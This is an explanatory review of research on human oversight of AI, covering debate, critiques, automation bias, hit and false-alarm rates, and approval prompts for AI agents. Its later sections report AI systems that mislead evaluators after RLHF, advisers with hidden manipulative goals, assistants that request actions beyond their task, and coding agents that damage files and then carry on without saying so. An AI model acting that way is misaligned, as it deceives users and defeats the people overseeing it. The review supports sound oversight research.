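*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judges with strong opinions. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims about the disease, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and could cite reference sources. The judges could ask questions in both set-ups.

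Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 sessions, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, over another 448. Because the starting points were nearly equal, the final ten-point gap is easier to interpret than the gap in the later study. Debate improved accuracy by 7 points, compared with 16 in the later study, but the judges also had less to correct. The sessions were not fully independent, since the same 68 people each took part in several. Most of the difference between the methods came from judges with mainstream views, who finished at 71% after debate and 56% after consultancy. Among the sceptics, the difference was under five points and could be due to chance.

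The 60% average for consultancy covers two very different situations, one where the consultant was right and one where the consultant was wrong. Rahman and colleagues report results for each separately, and combining their figures shows what questioning achieved in both.

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judge correct before | Judge correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
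| Wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |

The judges did 24 points worse after questioning a consultant who was wrong than they had before, so questioning did not reliably bring out errors.

The judges had some ability to tell good arguments from bad. When a judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, the judge ended up right in 75% of sessions. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge gave in about 51% of the time. Judges were therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to change their minds when the consultant was right as when he was wrong. That likelihood ratio is half the ratio of 3 for the agent's report in the earlier example. If the engineer persuades the manager to drop an objection, that is weak evidence that the objection was mistaken.

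### When the adviser is usually right

Working engineers and modern AIs are wrong less than half the time. Recchia and colleagues tested this more realistic case by telling people that the AI was correct most of the time but not always. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, questioned an early OpenAI model for several minutes, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI, when they asked it directly, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

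The participants answered about 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% after questioning the AI, but the AI alone answered 75% correctly. The average participant would therefore have scored higher by accepting every one of the AI's answers without asking anything. This was true even though the participants had received advice on how to question the AI, such as asking for specific facts before an overall answer, or starting a new conversation to see whether it would answer differently.

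However, accepting every answer would have caught none of the AI's errors, which is what an overseer is there to do. Each participant had one question that the AI had answered wrongly, 192 in all, and participants ended up right on 72 of them. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations to find out why. In 20, the AI supported the correct answer this time, although it had given the wrong one earlier. In another 12, the participant made a slip, already knew the answer, broke the rules or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, the participant got the AI to contradict itself, or pieced together the right answer by approaching the question from several angles. Skilful questioning therefore seems to have caught about a fifth of the AI's errors.

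The manager could use the same technique by asking the agent which households the new rule affects, asking in a separate conversation whether a particular household is affected, and comparing the answers. A contradiction would be a good reason to refuse the release until someone explains it. But Recchia and colleagues warn that the technique will not work against a system that is consistently mistaken or lies competently. An engineer who mistakenly believes that the database is closed to outsiders will say so however the manager phrases the question.

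Asking more questions does not necessarily lead to better answers. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people conversing with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone, and suggested that cross-examination might be one reason. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions people were less likely to be right if the conversation had gone beyond one exchange. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this does not show that the extra questions did harm. But it does make it plausible that the original success had a simpler explanation, with people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the AI when they didn't. That strategy would not help an overseer who never knows the answer.

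Half of the 192 participants also read an argument for each answer before asking questions. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a reliable difference. The arguments did help when the AI was wrong. This finding needs confirmation because it came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, but it agrees with the debate results. Asking the engineer, or the agent, for the best case against each release would also take an office little effort.

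### Do explanations help?

Overseers often ask for explanations, and AI systems readily supply them. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that an explanation improves a person's decision only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. Solving a maze, for example, may take a long time, but anybody can check whether a drawn route crosses a wall. An explanation of why the computer favoured that route would not help them check it. Most explanations are harder to check than a drawn route, because checking them takes as much knowledge as answering the question.

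If the engineer explains that he restructured the deduction module and that all dependencies resolve correctly, the manager has nothing to check, because he could say the same about a broken release. If he shows her the paragraph in the policy manual, a sample household and each step of the calculation, the explanation is likely to look different when the software is wrong, so she can find the mistake herself if there is one.

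An explanation that someone can't check may make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si and colleagues had people judge factual claims using either an AI's explanations or search results. People with explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied on the explanations too much when those were wrong. Explaining both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this overreliance, but was not clearly better than showing search results.

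Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, rewarding the answers that human evaluators prefer, and this can make errors harder for people to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports that after such training, the models it tested were better at convincing evaluators, who had limited time, that an answer was correct, but no better at the tasks themselves. Evaluators approved more wrong answers than before. No one had told the models to deceive anybody, but if the reward depends on approval, a persuasive wrong answer gets the same reward as a correct one.

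Later studies with human participants give little reason to think better guidance solves the problem. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer and an argument from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could investigate to check its answer. For a Lojban translation, the suggestions included looking up the exact meaning of the two words on which the answer depended.

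The group with the lists scored 73% and the group without them 74%, both about the same as the AI. Specialists had reviewed the lists for the cases where the AI was wrong, and thought that at least one question on each could lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues point to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Someone who has read a convincing answer may look for support for it, and will usually find some in 20 minutes on the internet.

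### Do critiques help?

A critique might help the overseer more than an explanation, because it points to a possible fault. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques written by AI helped people notice flaws in summaries. Elasky and colleagues, who review this work, add that AI critics can invent problems. They also cite Saunders and colleagues' finding that larger models are better critics but produce work that is harder to criticise.

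The overseer then has to decide whether the critique is right, which may be as hard as judging the original work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of research papers, including some reviews written by AI. The comment beside three AI criticisms of the same paper was "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable." Even scientists may only be able to judge whether a criticism sounds plausible when it falls outside their specialty. The casework manager would have the same problem with almost any criticism of the code.

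Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge, using AI models in every role. One model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Nothing was hidden from the judge. Adding the critic improved the judgements in three of five combinations of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. The improvement came mostly from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions.

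In the combinations that succeeded, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two that failed, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also did much less checking of its own once a critic was present, and summarised the critic's opinion as if it were evidence. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and people may behave differently from AI judges, but a human overseer might also check less once a second engineer joins the meeting.

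In the same experiments, the critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This suggests that an office could use one written objection per release instead of a long argument between engineers, which the manager might struggle to follow.

### How style affects the verdict

A debate gives the overseer someone to contradict the operator, but it also gives both sides a reason to be persuasive. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of persuasive technique in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story, then name the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's argument to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. They made it longer, filled it with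 jargon, added logical fallacies or reordered its points so that an early one would affect how people judged the rest. The side with the rewritten argument was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whichever suspect it accused. The study was too small to show which of the four techniques was responsible. The figure may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge. They also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the speaking order was fixed for each of the four stories, so the difference could come from the stories themselves.

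Only 30% of participants could say which side had used the technique. Of those, 48% agreed with that side, compared with 63% of the others. Jargon is probably the technique that should worry the manager most, because she expects an engineer to use technical language and cannot easily tell when it adds nothing. She could remove two of the four advantages by insisting that both sides write in plain English and keep to the same length.

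People who cited physical evidence for their verdicts named the culprit correctly 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other things, such as motive or opportunity. This is only a correlation, since the people who noticed the physical evidence may have been better judges in general, or may have read stories in which that evidence pointed more clearly to the culprit. But it fits with the rest of the research, because the meaning of physical evidence, such as a footprint, doesn't depend much on how well someone argues about it.

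### What the overseer should ask for

The manager should ask questions whose answers contain something she can check. For example, she can ask "Which households would get the wrong amount if the medical deduction were missing?" and calculate the benefit for a few of the households the engineer lists. If she asks "Is the medical deduction correct?", he can just say yes, which gives her nothing to check. If he can't name any observation that would count against his claim, further questions on that point are unlikely to help, and she needs another kind of evidence.

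She should also have access to a second expert who has a reason to disagree. In the debate experiments, the researchers told the second expert to disagree. A colleague whom the engineer asks for a quick look has no such instruction and may have good reasons to avoid an argument. The office could pay an engineer from another team to look for faults and give him credit for each real one. He shouldn't have to object when he finds none, since the critics who helped in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues were free to agree. But he does need to be good at finding faults in this kind of software, or his opinion will add no information.

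The second expert could be another AI. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions after talking to an AI adviser, such as whom to hire or which files a coding agent could open. In half the tasks the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired or gaining access to the user's whole home directory. It succeeded 65.4% of the time, but only 30.4% when a second AI read the participant's conversation and sent private warnings if it suspected manipulation. The second AI was a weaker model than the adviser and could not block anything.

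When the adviser was honest, the warnings made people follow its good advice less often, by 8.6 points on average. In the hiring task, the second AI sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. False alarms did less damage in the file task, because people who hesitated usually offered narrower access, such as uploading the specific files the agent needed. The manager could similarly respond to a doubtful warning by approving part of a release and holding back the rest.

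Wachowiak and colleagues tested advisers who were trying to steer people, and used a second AI to look for signs of steering in the conversation. An engineer who is honestly mistaken shows no such signs. To catch his mistakes, the second expert has to examine the software as well as the conversation, and show the manager something she can see for herself. If the expert says that applicants' records are open to the whole office, the manager can ask him to open one from her own computer.

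## How often do human overseers catch an AI's wrong decisions?

Many overseers have no second expert to consult and no time for a long exchange. They see an AI's recommendation on a loan, a job applicant, a scan or a benefits claim, accept or overrule it, and go on to the next case. Most know their field well but know very little about the system. Suppose the benefits office also has an AI that recommends a decision on each application, and the casework manager reviews these recommendations before any letters go out.

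In two medical experiments described below, reviewers reached the right answer in a fifth to a half of the cases where the AI was wrong. But someone who overrules every decision would catch every error, so the catch rate alone is a poor measure of oversight.

### Hits, false alarms and the cost of a block

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. An overseer's hit rate is the share of harmful outputs she blocks, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs she blocks.

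The theory separates how well she can tell harmful outputs from sound ones (her sensitivity) from how readily she intervenes (her response bias). In the standard model, every output gives her some impression that something is wrong. The impression is stronger on average for harmful outputs, and she blocks whenever it passes her threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

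d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. If she lowers her threshold, both rates rise but d′ stays the same.

Suppose that 2% of 10,000 recommendations are harmful, and that the manager blocks 60% of the harmful ones and 10% of the sound ones. She stops 120 of the 200 harmful recommendations but also 980 of the 9,800 sound ones, so only about 11% of her blocks are right. If each correct block prevents the whole harm, her blocks do more good than harm only if a harmful recommendation is more than about eight times as damaging as a wrongful block (980 divided by 120). This is easily true if the harm is a family wrongly refused food aid and a wrongful block means a day's delay, but it may not be true if every block delays a family's food aid by a month.

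Her d′ is about 1.5. With the same sensitivity, she could do any of the following:

| Readiness to block | Harmful outputs blocked | Sound outputs blocked | Blocks that are right | Blocking pays if a harmful output costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 2% | 24% | 3 wrongful blocks |
| Medium | 60% | 10% | 11% | 8 wrongful blocks |
| High | 84% | 30% | 5% | 17 wrongful blocks |

The last column compares each policy with never blocking. Going from medium to high readiness is harder to justify, because it catches 49 more harmful outputs but blocks 1,960 more sound ones. The extra blocks are worthwhile only if a harmful output is at least about 40 times as bad as a wrongful block. A memo telling the manager to be more vigilant may only lower her threshold for blocking in the same way. To help her tell harmful outputs from sound ones, the office has to give her better evidence,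 such as the old and new benefit amounts side by side.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the overseer's work. Without her, 98% of the outputs are sound. With her, 80 harmful outputs get through and she wrongly stops 980 sound ones, so accuracy falls to 89% even though she prevents 60% of the harm. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that equal accuracy can also hide a difference between two AI tools if one changes how much evidence people want before they decide and the other does not.

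### People and AI together

The largest reviews of the research mostly measure average performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and online crowdworkers. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to what a case-by-case overseer does.

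On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, and did 0.46 standard deviations better than the people alone. When the AI alone was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own.

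In one set of experiments in the review, the AI was 73% accurate in each task. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI did better without them. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If they are right, this would explain why a casework manager might improve an AI's decisions about unusual households but worsen its decisions about code.

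The same team has since extended the work to generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies and taking 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with an AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the extracted figures may be wrong. Still, the pattern matches that of the earlier review, which drew on almost entirely different studies.

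The first review found that explanations made no significant difference, while the second found larger gains over unaided people when the AI gave explanations. Those larger gains don't necessarily mean that explanations help people catch errors. If the AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their average score.

Trials with doctors have had similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a 2026 trial in which AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

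### Automation bias

These averages don't show what happens when the AI is wrong, which is when an overseer matters. The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and have since found it in ordinary medical practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received drugs they did not need.

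An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had simulated the AI and chosen its errors, so these figures are a poor estimate of how often radiologists miss a real product's errors.

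In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing a real AI system's answer with citations to medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Combining the study's figures shows how they did when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

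| Physician's final answer | AI right (644 decisions) | AI wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 31 |
| Wrong | 67 | 61 |

The physicians reached the right answer in 34% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and a wrong answer in 10% of the cases where the AI was right. The AI alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians, like the participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. If an overseer blocked 34% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones, and 2% of all outputs were harmful, blocking would do more good than harm only if letting a harmful output through were at least about 15 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

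Automation bias explains only some of the 61 misses. In 17 of them, the physician gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's. In the other 44, the physician had given a wrong answer before seeing the AI's. Those misses came from not knowing the answer, which a warning about automation bias would not fix.

The 17 reversals are still worrying because citations seem to have caused most of them. Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support. The citations may not be the only cause, since physicians who already found the answer convincing may have read them more generously. But these were specialists reading sources in their own field, and a lay overseer would find it even harder to see that a source does not support a claim. Explanations don't reliably protect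 experts either. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

Some studies report rates of automation bias that look much lower. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, they replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports harm from adopting the AI's errors in only 0.2% of observations in its trial. Both percentages measure how often the advice did damage overall, not how often overseers miss errors, because they include all the assessments where the AI was right and there was no error to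 adopt.

### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

Discrimination is a harder test, because the overseer may share the AI's bias or have reasons to tolerate it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan.

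The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic.

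The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, those who used the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those who used the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants.

Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one. A reviewer can therefore ignore much of an AI's good advice and still let its bias affect the decision.

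The professionals weren't tasked with looking for discrimination, and most would have earned more by following either AI every time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that giving professionals the last word doesn't remove bias, but weaker evidence about an overseer whose task is to find it. The professionals already had the information they needed to recognise the bias, so more explanation would probably have changed little. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, which their employers could provide.

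Unfairness, like a rare error, may show up only in the totals. Even if the manager learns that the benefits AI recommends refusing 12% of applications from one district and 8% from another, she needs to know what would count as fair to judge whether the difference is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier make this point in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), noting that oversight under the Act covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy. Where people disagree about the right outcome, as they do about fair hiring, it is hard to establish that an AI has misled an overseer, and the share of wrong decisions she catches depends on whose definition of fairness the office uses.

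### Experts and lay people

The more experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, including dermatologists, doctors who perform colonoscopies, and lay people judging news headlines and possible deepfakes. When the AI's answer contradicted their first answer, people switched in 34% of cases where the AI was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong.

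People were thus 1.7 times as likely to give way to good advice as to bad. The dermatology physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues gave way much more often, in 64% of cases when the advice was good and 35% when it was bad, but the ratio was similar, at 1.8. For the lay judges who questioned an AI about COVID-19 claims, it was about 1.5. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but none of these groups was twice as likely to give way to good advice as to bad. Berger and colleagues also found no systematic difference between high and low performers in how they used advice. Experts' main advantage seems to be that they more often know the answer before the AI gives its own.

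Berger and colleagues propose a procedure in which a person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. When Berger and colleagues simulated this with existing judgements, it was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

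However, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong. People who had reached the right answer themselves kept it 80% of the time when the AI disagreed, whereas the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. An office mainly worried about harmful errors might therefore keep the independent judgements but hold every case where the person and the AI disagree, instead of letting a second opinion settle it. This works only if the first person can do the task unaided, as the manager can when she calculates a sample of benefit amounts before looking at the AI's figures.

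### Rare errors and fading skills

The AI was wrong far more often in these experiments than most offices would tolerate. Its error rate was 30% in the later mammograms, 23% across the ten datasets and 12.5% in the dermatology study. If 2% of recommendations are harmful and the manager reviews 40 a day, she sees about four harmful ones a week. If the rate is 0.1%, she sees one every five weeks, so she gets little practice in recognising them and has good reason to expect the next recommendation to be sound.

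According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research on automation in aviation, medicine and the military explained both complacency and automation bias by how people divide limited attention. If so, a busy overseer will give less attention to a system that has hardly ever failed, and the catch rates from experiments may be too high for reliable systems. The same may apply to people who approve an AI agent's actions all day. This remains a prediction, because none of the experiments above varied the error rate to see whether the catch rate fell. Overseeing a system is also harder when it is more accurate than the overseer. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks how often doctors who are right 80% of the time could recognise the mistakes of an AI that is right 90% of the time.

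Overseers may also lose the skills they need to catch errors. If caseworkers stop calculating benefits by hand, they may become slower to notice a wrong amount, and new staff may never learn the skill. The evidence is mostly indirect. Berger and colleagues cite research in which people who relied on GPS learned their surroundings more slowly and less accurately. They also cite early education studies in which students learned less when they used AI as a crutch, although other studies found benefits when people tried a problem themselves first. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees' diagnostic reasoning may weaken, but it bases this largely on opinion papers and surveys. Experiments on human-AI performance can't settle the question because they seldom follow people for long enough. Until there is better evidence, it makes sense for the office to keep some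 manual casework, which the manager needs anyway to check the AI.

### Testing the overseer

An office usually doesn't know how many errors its overseer catches. *Crediting humans* finds little empirical knowledge of the real conditions that shape the decisions people and machines make together in consumer lending. This gap matters because, as In-Mind points out, people are more willing to accept an AI when a human is involved, whether or not the human improves anything.

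*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of testing whether human oversight meets the AI Act's requirements. In the first, an auditor would use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training and a warning about automation bias, and has a stop button. An overseer who never catches an error could pass all three items. In the second, overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers measure whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. Researchers could also compare several designs, such as different kinds of explanation, to see which helps overseers most.

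In the benefits office, an analyst could mix recommendations with known errors into the manager's usual work and remove them before they affected any applicant. The test would also need sound recommendations, because otherwise an overseer who blocked everything would get a perfect score. If the manager caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of the share she catches would be 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 73%. At a realistic error rate of 2%, the analyst would need 2,500 cases to include 50 errors. Using only 500 cases would save time, but one recommendation in ten would be wrong, which might make the manager more alert than usual.

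Langer, Lazar and Baum acknowledge that such tests are expensive. The tests require people trained in research methods, the results may not carry over to another office, and someone has to decide whether to repeat them whenever the system or the staff change. A test of fairness also needs an agreed answer to compare with the overseer's. As one compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and testing people only where its results are unclear. But an overseer can satisfy every item on a checklist and still miss most errors, so for decisions as serious as food aid, even a small test would be more informative than a longer checklist.

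The results would also be useful to the manager. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never got such feedback. If the manager learned that she catches wrong medical deductions but misses wrong household sizes, she could change what she checks first. However, the office can only plant kinds of errors that someone there has already thought of, so a good score on wrong benefit amounts would not show that she could spot an unfamiliar fault.

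## What happens when non-experts approve an AI agent's actions one by one?

So far the casework manager has judged finished work, such as a new version of the software or a recommendation on an application. Many AI agents also ask for permission while they work, such as before deleting a file or sending a message. An office could send those requests to the manager, and people who let an agent handle their email or travel already get such requests.

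An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one action before an agent carries it out. First, the model behind the agent proposes a tool call, a structured instruction such as "delete this file" or "send this text to this address". The program that runs the agent holds the call while it decides what to do. It may apply fixed rules, such as allowing the agent to read project files but requiring permission to delete them, or it may have a second AI model judge the call. If the program decides to ask, the person sees a description of the action and allows or refuses it. The person's choice therefore depends on when the program asks and how the prompt describes the action, both of which somebody else has already decided.

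### A simulated day with an agent

Yan tested how people without software backgrounds handle such requests. In August 2026, 113 American adults supervised an imaginary assistant through one day of emails and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The task required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach. The assistant asked to phone the airport, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, post publicly about the trip, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

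Participants saw the same plain-English descriptions in all three designs. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI model reviewed the actions beforehand, let eight run, and left ten for the participant to decide, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

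| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, rules set in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. The first difference is reliable, but the second was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

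A "never" rule works even when the user isn't paying attention, but participants who set rules in advance rarely chose it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so they still had to make most decisions when prompted. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under this design, participants approved 133 and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Both of the actions that touched private information were overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked only overreach. Only 10 of the 35 participants set one, although they couldn't have known in advance what the assistant would request.

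People who set rules in advance approved 67% of the overreach they were prompted about, compared with 40% in the first group and 46% in the second. Those who had chosen "never" saw no prompts for those actions, so the people who did see them may already have been more permissive. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because the blocking rates in the table count everyone, including people who saw no prompts. For example, 19 of the 35 people with advance rules let the assistant read their private messages, compared with 12 of the 34 who approved actions one by one. Setting a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't show why they approved more.

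Not every approval was a mistake. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, whether or not it harmed the user, and some people may have welcomed the extra protection. But some approvals contradicted what participants had said before the session about how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. In the group with advance rules, 56 of the overreach prompts concerned something the participant had said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them.

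The trip was imaginary, so nobody risked spending real money or sending real messages, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. The four categories were broad. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass, so "ask" may have been a sensible choice. In the second design, the AI reviewer referred every case of overreach to the participant, which a real one would not always do. Yan also added people to the advance-rules group after random assignment had ended. The differences were larger, at 25 and 19 points, when only the 16 randomly assigned members of that group are counted.

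Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so asking staff how they felt would not show an office which design blocked the most overreach.

### Too many prompts

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, including wiped drives and leaked passwords. The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let actions run without a prompt, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in one session. People tend to post about an agent when something has gone wrong, so these reports show ways that approval fails but can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

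Other users keep the prompts but stop reading them carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a sign of approval fatigue, which is the loss of attention that comes from answering the same kind of request repeatedly. One interviewee said having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

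Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone does not establish fatigue, though it is often taken as evidence of it. Yan's participants, who were new to the task and had only 18 prompts to answer, allowed 94% of the actions that the task required. If nearly all of a coding agent's requests are reasonable, a careful person would approve nearly all of them too. An office therefore can't tell from an approval rate whether its overseer is reading the prompts. For the same reason, letting software learn from past approvals which actions to allow automatically would be risky, since it might learn from approvals given without thought.

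A person who answers an agent's approval requests usually also wants the agent to finish the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this double role as one of the main difficulties of overseeing agents. The user has to judge whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate while pursuing her own goal, and reading each request carefully delays the result she wants.

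### Commands instead of consequences

Reading a prompt carefully helps only if it contains the relevant information. In 31 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, the prompt gave the user too little information. Prompts for coding agents commonly show the command to be run but not what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever instructions are in a file called setup.py. The command looks routine, but a programmer who hasn't opened the file knows little more about what it will do than the casework manager would.

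The options on a prompt can also be misleading. In another of their examples, a user asked an agent to replace one word in one file. The prompt offered to stop asking about the editing command in future, so a user who accepted would have permitted many later edits while thinking about a single word.

The casework manager could not judge a command that opened the folder of applicants' records to the whole office, but she could refuse it at once if the prompt said "Everyone on the office network will be able to read applicants' files". She also can't count on the agent to tell her afterwards if an action did damage. In 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent had responded to the damage, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

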